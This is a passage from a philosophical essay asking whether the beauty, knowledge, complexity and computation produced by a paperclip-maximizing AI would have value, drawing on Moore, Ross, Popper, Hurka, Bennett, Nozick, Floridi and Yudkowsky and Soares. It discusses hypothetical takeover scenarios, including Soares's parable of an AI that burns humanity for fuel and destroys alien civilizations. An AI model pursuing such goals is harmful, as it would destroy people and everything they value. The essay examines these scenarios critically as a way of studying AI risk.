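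Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and ethics, defended a position between the conclusions Moore drew from his two worlds and Ross drew from his universe without minds. In *The Practice of Value* (2003), he held that a thing can have value when nobody appreciates it, but that its value has little point unless valuers can engage with it in suitable ways. A good novel is good while it sits unread on the shelf, and somebody realizes its value by reading it with understanding.

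This explains why unseen beauty can seem both good and pointless. The lattice would have a value that anyone able to appreciate it could realize, but nobody will if the AI keeps every possible admirer away forever. It is still unclear how much the lattice adds to the total good in that universe. A follower of Raz could count a small amount for it, as Moore did for unseen beauty in 1903, or could say that unrealized value is more like an opportunity and count nothing until somebody appreciates the lattice.

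In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be a combination, such as having knowledge or being aware of true beauty while also wanting and enjoying these things. On this view, pleasure in many other things is worthless, and so is an awareness of beauty that brings no pleasure. Shelly Kagan explored a similar idea in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009).

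Both were writing about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, so their views do not settle whether a lattice nobody enjoys makes the universe better. Kagan's idea even requires some things to be good whether or not anyone enjoys them, since otherwise there would be nothing good to enjoy. Someone could accept a composite view of well-being and still agree with Moore that unseen beauty has a little impersonal value. But anyone who accepts that view and also thinks only well-being matters will conclude that the lattice has no value until somebody enjoys it.

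These views have different consequences for a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing and for one that is conscious but cares about beauty only when it is useful.

| View | Beauty of the machinery if the maximizer is unconscious | Beauty of the machinery if it is conscious but indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Moore in 1903 | Very little value | Little more, because awareness adds little without admiration |
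| Moore in 1912 | None | Perhaps some, if its awareness of the machinery includes feeling |
| Ross | None | None in the machinery itself, though the AI's states of mind might be good |
| Raz | Value that nobody realizes | Probably the same, if using a thing is not appreciating it |
| Parfit's composite | No benefit to anyone | No benefit to the AI, because it doesn't enjoy the beauty |

### An optimizer that feels nothing

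In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky ends his example of discoveries that nobody savors by saying that a universe with no one to bear witness to it "might as well not be". He gives no argument for this claim, and it is stronger than his fragility thesis needs. If he had agreed with Moore's 1903 view, he could have said that the unwitnessed discoveries were worth almost nothing and kept his thesis.

Bearing witness is also easier than savoring. A bored security guard who watches a museum's cameras all night bears witness to the paintings without savoring them. A conscious maximizer that never enjoys anything might be enough if value requires only a witness, but not if somebody has to savor the discoveries.

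In *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a powerful optimizer would need to be conscious. Their best guess is that efficiency won't require consciousness at all, and that superintelligences will be able to optimize the universe without it. They stress that they don't understand the question well enough to answer it confidently.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue chose moves by estimating its chances of winning, and it would not have played more efficiently if its designers had given it pleasure and pain instead. They also point out that some enthusiasts once wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build an AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares think a better understanding of thinking has almost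 always revealed more ways to do it, so they doubt that the human way is the only one.

The comparison with Deep Blue is better evidence about pleasure than about consciousness. A chess program needs some way to rank positions, and a number does that as well as a feeling. But Deep Blue did not have to understand its own reasoning, redesign itself or form a picture of the whole world. If consciousness is useful for anything, it may be useful for tasks like these. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the most efficient way to do some very deep kind of thinking might naturally be conscious, but they reply that an AI with an alien goal probably would not need to use most of its matter and energy for that kind of thinking.

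If they are right about this, even a maximizer with some consciousness would leave most of its universe unseen. A conscious planner might direct billions of unconscious factories. The planner would know how much steel each factory used and how many paperclips it made, but it might never form an image of any of them.

Consciousness could be a byproduct good too. If awareness helped an AI to plan, a paperclip maximizer would have a reason to be aware, just as it has a reason to do physics. Experience would then be a means to paperclips, and the experience requirement would be a weaker objection to the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think the opposite is more likely. They expect an AI that started without consciousness to have no reason to acquire it, and think a conscious AI might remove its consciousness if it did not serve the AI's goals. If forced to make up a number, they would put the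 chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at significantly less than 50%.

### A mind that sees the beauty and does not care

Suppose instead that the maximizer is conscious and stays that way. It is aware of every curve in the lattice because it is checking for cracks. It would replace the lattice with an ugly one if that saved a ton of steel.

The AI consciously experiences the lattice, so the lattice meets the experience requirement in its plainest form. But that form seems too easy to satisfy, because it requires only awareness, and people who think that beauty needs an audience usually mean more than that.

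Moore pointed out that a man can see a beautiful picture and see nothing beautiful in it, because he notices its other qualities. Someone might hear every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and miss the relations between the notes that make up its melodies and harmonies. In the same way, a maximizer that looked only for cracks could miss the grace of the lattice, even with perfect eyesight.

A more thorough maximizer might work out exactly which shapes humans would have found beautiful and why. Moore thought that such knowledge was not enough, because a person who sees a picture's beautiful qualities and knows that they are beautiful must also feel an emotion that suits them. An art dealer who can explain everything fine about a painting but feels only pleasure at its price does not have the experience that Moore valued.

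The maximizer might feel something like the dealer's pleasure. When it sees that the lattice is sound, it might be delighted at the thought of the extra paperclips. It would then be aware of a beautiful thing and also feel something, so Moore's condition of 1912 may be met, but its delight is about the paperclips. Moore thought that an emotion suited to one object could be worthless or worse when directed at another, and that admiration for something ugly was often a positive evil. He did not discuss delight at a pointless goal in the presence of something beautiful. If only the paperclips please the maximizer, it would be just as pleased with an ugly lattice of the same strength, so the lattice's beauty contributes nothing to the pleasure.

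This is a special difficulty for beauty, because one can use a beautiful thing without attending to what makes it beautiful. The lattice holds up the factories whether or not the AI notices its shape. Knowledge is different. Sidgwick thought it could exist only in minds, and an AI that uses a theory of physics to design a factory has to use the content that makes the theory knowledge.

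## Knowledge held only as a tool

Even if the paperclip AI has to use the content of its theories, those theories may not be what philosophers mean when they call knowledge good. The argument's second premise requires the AI's products to be the real goods rather than look-alikes, and people use "knowledge" for several different things.

### What the AI might have

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* treats true beliefs, justified beliefs, knowledge and understanding as different cognitive successes. An AI that has to keep millions of mining drills running, for example, might have stored information, or a model that makes good predictions, without clearly having any of these successes.

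| What the AI has | Example | What a paperclip maximizer would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information | A record of every drill's vibrations | Building and correcting its models |
| A reliable predictive model | A program that forecasts breakdowns, although no part of it represents their cause | Scheduling repairs |
| Justified true belief | A correct, well-supported belief that a certain drill will break tomorrow | Deciding whether to stop that drill today |
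| Understanding | A grasp of why metal cracks under repeated strain | Designing a better drill, or one that works on a colder planet |

Stored information has the weakest claim to be good in itself. Tree rings record centuries of droughts, but hardly anyone thinks a forest is valuable because it contains weather data. A predictive model also picks out patterns in the data. But people predicted the tides in many harbors long before Newton explained them, and their tables would have been useless for working out the tides on another planet.

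Whether the AI has justified true beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. An unconscious AI could have billions of beliefs if a belief is a state that represents the world and guides action, but it has none if beliefs have to be conscious. The justification requirement is easier to meet, because an AI that couldn't tell strong evidence from weak would often rely on the wrong forecasts.

Most philosophers think that knowledge also requires that the belief not be true merely by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right has good reason to believe what it shows, but doesn't know the time. Hurka (2024) argued that true belief and justification are worth more when they are connected. A paperclip maximizer would also want them connected, since a method that is right by luck will probably be wrong the next time.

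The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the question of why knowledge is worth more than true belief back to Plato's *Meno*. Socrates points out that a traveler with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will arrive as surely as one who knows the way. He suggests that knowledge is better because it is tied down, and so is harder to lose than correct opinion. That stability would be useful to the AI, but a practical advantage doesn't show that knowledge is better in itself.

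Carter and Gordon report in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* that Duncan Pritchard thinks the special value people attribute to knowledge really belongs to understanding why something is so. He thinks such understanding always involves a strong cognitive achievement, roughly a success that takes considerable skill or overcomes a serious obstacle. A child can learn from a teacher that the moon causes tides without understanding how.

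The AI would need some understanding to invent things and to cope with unfamiliar stars, but most of its machinery would not need any. One research center could work out why metals crack and send every factory a list of safe loads. So even if the AI's science includes the most valuable kind of knowledge, very little of the computing in the paperclip future may involve it.

### Popper's unread tables

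It would matter much less whether the AI has beliefs if knowledge could exist outside anyone's mind. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1968) defended this possibility in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. He distinguished physical things, states of mind, and a "third world" made up of the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. For Popper, subjective knowledge is a state of mind or a disposition to act, while objective knowledge belongs to the third world and needs no knower.

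Popper imagined a disaster that destroys all machines and everything people have learned about making and using them. If libraries survived and people could still learn from books, civilization could recover after much suffering. If the libraries were destroyed too, recovery would take many millennia. He took this to show that the contents of books are real and partly independent of the minds that produced them. The example shows how much difference a library can make, but only to people who later read it.

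Popper's example of the logarithm tables is closer to the paperclip future. A computer calculates logarithms to 50 decimal places and prints them in a series of books. The books go to libraries, but people find them too cumbersome to use, and perhaps nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper thought every figure still contained objective knowledge.

Popper thought that a book must be decipherable in principle to contain objective knowledge, but that nobody has to decipher it. The obvious objection is that an unread book holds only possible knowledge, because it is just paper with black spots on it until someone understands it. Popper replied that a wasps' nest is still a nest after the wasps have deserted it. Visitors from space might read the logarithm tables for the first time after the human race had died out. By this standard, the physics that the paperclip AI leaves in a vault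 is knowledge even after the AI has shut down.

Popper also thought that much objective knowledge is an unintended by-product. An animal pushes through the undergrowth to reach water, others follow because the way is now easier, and eventually there is a path that none of them planned. Similarly, people invented the counting numbers, then found that some were prime and that there were hard questions about them. If this is right, knowledge can arise without anyone aiming at it.

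But Popper was explaining what scientific knowledge is, and his category of objective knowledge is too broad to serve as a list of things that are good in themselves. It includes false theories and even unsolved problems, so a library full of mistaken physics would contain plenty of it. A perfectionist who admires the AI's physics presumably admires it partly for being true.

The reply about the nest is also about what a thing is, not what it is worth. An unopened bottle of medicine is still medicine because it could cure someone, but it hasn't made anyone healthier. Likewise, the unread tables could be knowledge without yet having produced whatever makes knowledge worth having.

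Being decipherable is also a very weak condition for knowledge. A printer that produced every possible string of 50 digits would include the correct decimals for each logarithm among the wrong ones, and any visitor who knew the language could read them. Nobody would think the printer had greatly increased the world's knowledge. One could answer that the printing must depend on a process that reliably produces truths, as a working logarithm program does. The AI's physics would meet that condition.

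The view that theories are valuable apart from any book or mind faces a further problem. Popper held that there are theories "in themselves" that nobody has ever produced or understood. If those are already valuable, the AI adds no value by working them out. If they become valuable only when something records them, we need to explain why storing them in ink or computer memory makes the difference.

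### Proofs ahead of their readers

Mathematicians now have something a little like Popper's tables. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the results came from an internal model. It also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

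Readers have found it much harder to keep up. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Someone who trusts Lean's computer check can be justified in believing a theorem without understanding why it is true.

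Even the justification can be less simple than it looks. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen found that the proof checked in Lean did not match the one in the written paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, people reading the paper would be trying to understand one argument while relying on a check of another.

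OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The withdrawn manuscripts contain objective knowledge in Popper's sense, just as the correct ones do, which is another reason not to assume that everything in his category is valuable.

The manuscripts are not byproduct goods, because OpenAI wanted mathematical results and plans to pay for workshops on understanding them. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that an advisory group of experts described the manuscripts' publication as the start of a process, because people still have to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics. This suggests that mathematicians want more than a store of correct proofs. But they might want to understand the proofs for themselves even if the model already did, so their reaction is only weak evidence that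 unread proofs have no value. No one knows whether the model understands what it has proved.

### Moore against Ross

Even if the AI has knowledge in the fullest sense, it is not obvious that knowledge is good in itself. In *The Ideal*, Moore concluded that it has "little or no value by itself", although he thought it an essential part of the greatest goods. This, he thought, explained why Plato and Aristotle ranked some knowledge so highly. In his view, they were right that the best states of mind include knowledge, but it owes most of its importance to what accompanies it.

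Moore was thinking mainly of affection and the enjoyment of beauty, which he thought worth more when people correctly believe that what they love or enjoy is real. Knowing more about a beautiful thing can also make enjoying it more valuable. An astronomer's admiration of Saturn's rings, for example, may be worth more because she knows what they are made of. The AI might know the position of every lump of ice in the rings, but if it feels no admiration, Moore would see very little value in its knowledge.

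Ross disagreed, and put knowledge on his short list of basic goods. In *The Right and the Good* he asked readers to compare two universes with equal virtue and equal happiness, distributed in the same way, but in one people understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this universe was better.

Most people would probably agree with him, but the example doesn't test the value of knowledge by itself. The better-informed people also have virtue and pleasure, so Moore could say that their knowledge is valuable because it forms an organic unity with those other goods. To decide between the two views, we would have to remove the virtue and pleasure from both universes and see whether the one with more physics still seemed better. A conscious paperclip maximizer that enjoys nothing and cares about nobody is close to that case, and it is much less clear that its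 universe improves when it discovers a new particle.

Ross can reply that people's judgments about such a strange mind are unreliable, and that something can be clearly good even when nothing else is. A small pleasure in an otherwise miserable life is still good. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on readers who already share his view.

Ross also counted knowledge as a state of mind. If an unconscious machine has no mind, his list doesn't support the claim that its knowledge of physics has value. His view supports the argument for byproduct goods only if the maximizer is conscious, or if someone can show that a mind need not be conscious.

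### Extent and dominance

Not all knowledge seems equally worth having. Ross wondered whether it could be good to know the number of stories in a building, apart from how that fact relates to others. He decided that even here a correct opinion is better than a mistaken one. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a correct opinion is better than no opinion. Hurka thinks a fundamental law of science is worth knowing in itself, but the number of blades of grass in a lawn is not.

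In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka proposed two measures that explain the difference. The extent of a belief is how much its content covers in space, time and number of objects. A law about every electron has vastly more extent than a belief about one blade of grass. The dominance of a belief is how much other knowledge it explains. Newton's law of gravity explains the tides, the orbits of planets and the fall of an apple, whereas the number of blades of grass explains very little.

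Both measures are formal, meaning that they depend on the scope and organization of beliefs and not on whether the subject appeals to people. So a perfectionist who uses them can't dismiss a deep theory of metal just because the AI wants it for making paperclips. But Hurka argued for formal measures from the Aristotelian idea that rationality is essential to human beings, and the AI isn't human. Someone who applies the measures to the AI needs another reason to think that well-organized knowledge is good in any mind.

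To see what a measure of knowledge has to do, suppose one AI knows the positions of a trillion grains of sand and nothing that connects them. Another knows one fundamental law, which explains a thousand narrower laws, each of which explains a million observations. A crude scoring rule would give each belief one point, plus one point for every other belief it explains.

- The catalog of sand scores 1,000,000,000,000, one for each grain.
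- The fundamental law scores 1 + 1,000 + 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,001,001.
- The narrower laws score 1,000 × (1 + 1,000,000) = 1,000,001,000 altogether.
- The observations score 1,000,000,000.

The physics scores about 3 billion in total, and the catalog scores more than 300 times as much. Dominance isn't enough to put the physics first if every isolated fact also counts fully. The physics scores higher only if a belief, apart from what it explains, is worth less than about one five-hundredth of a point. Extent is a reason to set the value that low, because each position concerns one grain at one moment.

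The digits of pi are a harder case. A short formula generates the first trillion digits, and in a sense it explains every one of them. On the same crude scoring, the formula gets a trillion points for what it explains, about 500 times as many as all the laws of physics together. Extent doesn't obviously help, since a truth about pi either holds everywhere or isn't about any place at all. One could count explanations only when they account for different kinds of fact. A trillion digits from one formula would then add little, but the link between tides and orbits would still count. This change is sensible, but it requires a way to decide when two facts differ in kind.

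Someone could defend knowledge about the sand in a similar way. If the AI understood how wind and water had moved the grains, their positions would support and illustrate a theory. The catalog is trivial because nothing connects its entries, not because they are about sand.

A goal about paperclips could favor either sort of knowledge. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has good reason to look for general laws, because one law can improve factories around many stars. An AI that wants to keep a trillion paperclips exactly where they are would need a huge list of their positions and enough engineering to protect them. Both goals are alien, but the resulting knowledge would rank very differently on Hurka's measures.

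Even the maximizer would accumulate far more inventory records than scientific laws. It would need to know how much iron each asteroid held and how worn each drill was. It might also replace explanations with tables. If calculating the strength of a wire from basic physics takes a million steps and looking it up takes one, the maximizer should look it up when a factory needs the answer every second. People printed logarithm tables for the same reason. The maximizer would still have some deep knowledge if it kept the theory behind the tables.

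### Questions nobody would ask

People study the Etruscan language and the courtship of dinosaurs without expecting much practical benefit. An AI that never wanted knowledge for its own sake would study such subjects only if the answers might help it make paperclips. It might study human history to predict how rivals from another planet would behave, or reconstruct the minds of extinct animals to learn what kinds of minds evolution produces. Once it could predict rivals well enough, it would have no reason to find out what one medieval village was like.

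It would also stop early on the questions it did ask. A physicist who has an accurate formula may spend years wondering why it works. The maximizer would do this only if knowing why might help it improve a design or predict where the formula would fail. It might therefore know some constants to 30 decimal places without ever trying to find out why they have those values.

These gaps make the AI's knowledge narrower, but they don't by themselves make any piece of it less valuable. A physicist who knows no history doesn't understand gravity any less. Whether wanting knowledge only as a means lowers its value is a separate question, which would arise even if the AI knew everything.

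But on Hurka's second measure, narrowness can do some further damage, because a law gains dominance from the other knowledge it explains. Suppose the AI never investigates 400 of the thousand subjects covered by the narrower laws in the example above. It then lacks those 400 laws and the 400 million observations under them, so the fundamental law's score falls from about 1 billion to about 600 million. The law is just as true and could explain just as much, but the AI has less knowledge for it to explain.

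Hurka's measures may also miss part of what is lost. Facts about what one extinct species thought cover a small number of animals on one planet for a short time, and they probably explain little else. By extent and dominance, knowing them may be worth hardly more than knowing where some grains of sand lie. Many people would think it worth far more, because those animals had thoughts. If they are right, the value of knowledge also depends on its subject, and the paperclip AI would be missing some of the most valuable knowledge.

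## Complexity and computation

The second premise also covers complexity and computation. People who admire complexity are often thinking of living things, great novels or old cities. A galaxy full of machinery might have plenty of the same quality, depending on how one measures complexity.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string and then stops. To apply the measure to a physical object, one first describes the object as such a string, at a chosen level of detail.

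A row of a million identical paperclips has low complexity. A program that describes the row only has to describe one paperclip and repeat it, and writing the number one million in binary takes 20 bits. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but they also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them.

A string of coin tosses usually has no such shortcut. The notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) explain that a string's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the whole string and an instruction to print it. For almost every string, the complexity isn't much less than the length. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that short. If *k* is 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

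Random noise therefore scores highest, so this measure can't track value. If the paperclip AI shuffled all the letters in its theory of physics, the text would become more complex by this measure but useless.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, argued that this quantity is best thought of as a measure of randomness. Organized things usually have less of it than random strings of the same length, because their parts have to work together. A cell's genome, for example, has to keep the cell alive, and much of the information it does contain comes from accidents of evolution. The AI's factory network would score fairly low if the factories followed one design. Rust would raise the score, so good maintenance would help keep it low.

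### Logical depth

Bennett preferred a measure he called logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. In the blog post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he treats this program as the most plausible explanation of the object, and its running time as the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A deep object contains evidence that it took a lot of work to produce.

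The shortest program might be very slow when another program only slightly longer is fast, so Bennett's full definition takes account of all the programs that produce the object. Imagine a monkey typing random programs into a computer. Let P(x) be the probability that its program produces the string *x*, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t* steps deep, with *b* bits of confidence, if

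Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

Suppose P(x) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the probability of producing *x* within a billion steps is 2⁻¹⁰³⁰. The ratio is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, so *x* is a billion steps deep with 20 bits of confidence. A claim that *x* had a quick origin would require something less likely than tossing 20 tails in a row.

A random string is shallow because a program can just print it. A string of zeros is shallow too. The digits of pi might be deep, since the known short programs have to calculate them, but nobody has proved that no faster short program exists. Cells are deep because a long evolution is the only plausible way to produce them. The factory network would probably be deep if its design required a long search that no simple program could avoid.

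Copying something adds very little depth. Bennett pointed out that one bacterium seems much more complex than none, but only slightly less complex than the bottleful of descendants it soon produces. Age doesn't guarantee depth either, since an old rock is shallow if a computer can quickly simulate how it aged. The AI's first successful factory might therefore be nearly as deep as a galaxy of copies that had been running for a billion years.

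Depth matches what we admire in organisms and hard-won theories much better than Kolmogorov complexity does, but some rubbish is also deep. Bennett found a pull-tab from a beer can outside his hotel and called it a "trivial and worthless byproduct of biological evolution". It was still deep, because it would be very unlikely to exist without a civilization that made beer cans. When an audience member asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much."

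A steel paperclip is probably deep for the same reason, although a row of identical symbols representing paperclips is not. If depth made things good, one paperclip on the floor would be worth a large fraction of the civilization that produced it. The floor might be worth nearly as much, because Bennett thought the pull-tab probably made the ground beneath it almost as deep as that civilization.

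Depth also doesn't measure some of the losses people care about most. Bennett said that bacteria that have just died are probably still quite deep, and become shallow only as they decay. The same should be true of a person who died a minute ago. Depth might be part of what makes a theory or an organism impressive, but something else has to explain why theories and organisms are worth more than litter and corpses.

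### Unity in diversity

An older idea is that a good thing unites many different parts. The philosopher G. W. Leibniz wrote in the *Monadology* (1714) that God had made a world with as much variety as possible, combined with the greatest possible order. He had already recognized in 1686 that order has to mean more than following some rule, since even dots scattered at random on paper all lie on some curve that follows a rule. When the rule is extremely complicated, he wrote, people call the pattern irregular.

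Leibniz thought that everything ultimately consisted of simple substances that perceive the rest of the universe, however dimly. His best possible world therefore had perceivers everywhere, so his praise for its unity in diversity doesn't show that this quality would be good in machinery that nothing perceives.

Robert Nozick made unity in diversity the center of a theory of value in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He called it organic unity, a phrase Moore had used in a different sense. Nozick held that organic unity makes a thing valuable and that it comes in degrees. A thing has more of it if its parts are more diverse or more tightly unified, with the other factor held fixed, though more diverse parts are harder to unify.

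Nozick gave no formula, but a crude one illustrates this. The score is the number of kinds of part multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for how tightly they are connected. A row of identical paperclips has one kind of part and no connections, so it scores 0. A heap of 1,000 different pieces of scrap scores only 1 if the connection is 0.001. A factory with 200 kinds of part, connected at 0.9, scores 180. A million identical factories still have only 200 kinds of part. But if the AI adapts them to 50 types of star, each requiring 20 new kinds of part, the network has 1,200 kinds. It then scores 600 even if the connection falls to 0.5.

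| | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Unity in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of identical paperclips | Low | Low as a pattern, but probably high for real steel paperclips | Very low, because the parts are all alike |
| Random string | As high as its length allows | Low | Very low, because nothing connects the digits |
| Digits of pi | Low | Possibly high | Unclear, since one rule connects the digits but there are few kinds of digit |
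| Living cell | Lower than a random string of equal length | High | High |
| Factory network | Fairly low if most factories are copies | High, but not much higher than one factory | High if different parts depend on each other |

The best candidates for valuable complexity in the paperclip economy are the things that keep it going, such as self-repairing probes and factories that can adapt to different stars. The paperclips themselves are poor candidates. But an optimizer would limit the diversity of its machines wherever it could, because a design with one kind of bolt is usually easier to maintain than one with five.

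Nozick argued that organic unity explains how people already rank things. They prefer a painting that unites varied colors and themes to a monotonous one, and Newton's physics to Kepler's narrower laws. They rank people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks. Nozick thought that pleasure might be valuable for other reasons, but he hoped that organic unity would account for about 90% of the differences in intrinsic value. On this view, a thing can be valuable without having a mind. Hurka sees no contradiction in saying that non-mental things are good, and he suggests that people who value whole ecosystems value the same kind of unity that others find in knowledge and achievement.

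The blog post *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) argues that Nozick offers little evidence that people's rankings follow organic unity, and that his theory is less intuitive than the claim that pleasure is good. The theory is also hard to apply to the paperclip future, because Nozick's examples are mostly living things, or works that people made to enjoy or understand. People may rank a dog above a worm because the dog feels more, and Newton's theory above Kepler's because it gives them more understanding. To separate these explanations from organic unity, one needs a case of something highly unified that has no feelings and that nobody enjoys or understands for its own sake. The factory network is such a case, so we can't use the rankings of Nozick's examples to judge how good it is.

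Nozick worried that his view would make Nazi concentration camps valuable, because they were highly organized. He distinguished organized unity from organic unity, and argued that a camp need not be valuable, because its purpose was to destroy organic unities. The AI's factories are harder to classify. They destroy forests, people and cultures, but only because these contain useful atoms. The factories might still count as organic unities if the purpose of the destruction matters, but they probably don't if its effect matters, at least while there is still something to destroy.

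His theory also gives valuers a role. He thought that celebrating or caring for a valuable thing unites a person with it, which is valuable too. Nobody in the paperclip future does this. And although he believed that people don't decide what value is like, he favored the view that it exists only because they choose that there be values. Anyone who applies his theory to a world after human extinction has to explain why that earlier choice still counts.

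### Floridi's information objects

Luciano Floridi goes much further in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, arguing that being an information object is enough to make a thing worthy of some moral respect. Everything that exists can be described as an information object, so a person, a river and a computer program all qualify. According to Brey (2008), the central claim of Floridi's information ethics is that all information objects have intrinsic moral value because of what they are.

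The best argument for Floridi's view is historical. People who once cared only about their own group came to care about strangers, then about animals, and in some cases about plants and ecosystems. Each time, they decided they had been excluding something for a bad reason. Floridi asks why this process should stop at living things. The respect he proposes is minimal, and other considerations can override it.

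The obvious objection is that Floridi's view attributes value to too many things. The AI's physics is an information object, but so are the paperclips, a random string and the iron ore that the AI dug up. *The value added of organized information* (2015) recognizes that the view implies that everything has intrinsic value, and proposes distinguishing levels of organization, from matter through life and minds to society and culture. This is a sensible repair, but value then depends mostly on organization, and we still have to ask which kinds of organization are good. *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* objects to an earlier step, treating value as one of the basic categories of what exists.

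Even if every object deserves some respect, it doesn't follow that making more objects improves the world, just as respect for people doesn't imply a duty to create more of them. Floridi's main moral concern is preventing entropy, his term for the destruction or corruption of information objects. An AI that breaks up the Earth to make paperclips causes a great deal of it. Under information ethics, the AI might deserve some credit for its factories, but there is a much clearer reason to condemn it for breaking up the Earth.

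### Soares's puppet shows

Soares wrote a parable in 2023 to mock the idea that complexity could redeem a future without people. He reprinted it, lightly edited, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. In the parable, an engineer isn't worried about AI because he values complexity and things achieving complex goals. At that moment an AI becomes superintelligent, burns every human for fuel, destroys the rest of the biosphere and rips apart stars with young alien civilizations around them.

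The AI then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches, in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances that satisfy drives the AI acquired in training. The AI never had feelings, and it long ago had unfeeling probes take it apart. But no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and many depend chaotically on tiny details of their surroundings, so they are complex "in the technical sense." Soares asks sarcastically whether this complexity makes the tale a happy one.

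It obviously doesn't. But the story has a massacre, no audience and a lot of pointless babble, and any of these could explain the reader's reaction. We can change these one at a time.

If a species instead died out peacefully, and a probe it left behind filled lifeless galaxies with the same shows, this would still seem like a waste, but it would no longer be horrifying. The massacre would have made the original story dreadful even if the AI had gone on to build something wonderful, so it is not evidence about whether the shows are good.

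If an audience enjoyed the shows, the future would seem much better. But it would also seem better if the audience enjoyed a blank wall, so the improvement may come from the pleasure and not from the complexity. Many people would prefer an audience that watches endlessly varied shows to one that gets exactly as much pleasure from a single repeated syllable, but they might be responding to the richer experience, which a theater without spectators can't provide.

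In the next case, the puppets again have no audience, but they perform new plays with plots, jokes and characters as good as any that human beings have written. It is less obvious here that the universe has gained nothing, and Moore in 1903 would have allowed that these plays might have a little value. Like his beautiful world, they are hard to imagine without becoming a sort of audience oneself.

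To test whether complexity has value by itself, we have to leave out the killing, the audience and the purpose. We can compare a galaxy where no two of the puppets' utterances are alike with one where every puppet repeats the same syllable. It is hard to see a reason to prefer the first. If a puppet says something new only because the air is a millionth of a degree warmer, the variety is mostly noise, which increases Kolmogorov complexity but not unity in diversity.

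So the parable is a good answer to the engineer, who didn't say what kind of complexity he valued, but it does little damage to Nozick's theory. It also bears little on the argument about byproducts, because the AI wants the shows themselves, just as the maximizer wants paperclips. The byproducts would be the probes, the stellar engineering and the physics behind them, which Soares barely describes.

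Another part of the parable is a bigger problem for Nozick. A second engineer remarks that humans would also look obsessive to a machine that wanted only titanium cubes. People would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations that seemed varied to them but alike to the machine. A measure of diversity has to specify which differences count. We may see a billion factories as copies while the AI distinguishes thousands of types by how they handle wire. A defender of Nozick could count the differences that affect how the parts work together, and by that standard the AI might be right that its factories are diverse.

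On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a diverse civilization might someday, with suitable safeguards, want to include some aliens who care about neither variety nor sentience, because such minds could add something unique and interesting. A galaxy of puppet shows might likewise be a worthwhile curiosity in a universe with many other civilizations to wonder at it. It would then have value as part of a larger whole, but the paperclip future has no such whole.

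### Running a program and having its result

An AI that filled several galaxies with computers would perform an enormous number of operations. Perhaps computation is good whatever it computes, in which case the AI's future would be extremely valuable.

If every operation were good in itself, an inefficient program would do more good than an efficient one. Suppose the AI has to sort a list of a million asteroids by size. A crude program that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while an efficient one needs only about 20 million. Both produce the same list, but the crude program would do about 25,000 times as much good. A processor that switched one bit on and off forever would eventually do more good than either.

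It is also hard to say which physical processes count as computation. Bennett mentions proofs that some very simple physical systems, including a single particle bouncing in a suitable box, can carry out any digital computation if they start in the right state. One could set the particle up so that it enters a certain region only if White has a winning strategy in chess. Bennett rejects this ability as a measure of complexity, because a system can have it without ever doing anything complex. If we count every physical process as computation, a star already performs a vast number of operations, and an AI that takes the star apart to build computers may not increase the total.

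It is much more plausible that a computation is good because of what it realizes, such as a proof, a mind or a simulation of a galaxy. The value could then lie in the result or in the running. A program that searches for a proof produces a text that remains after the program stops, and if the proof is what matters, running the same search again adds no value. A conscious mind is different because, if a computer can have experiences at all, it presumably has them while the program is running, and a stored copy feels nothing.

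Logical depth is a property of the result, so two identical strings are equally deep even if one took a year to calculate and the other was copied in a second. Someone who values depth should therefore be equally happy with the copy, but a person who values the activity of working things out would care which string was calculated.

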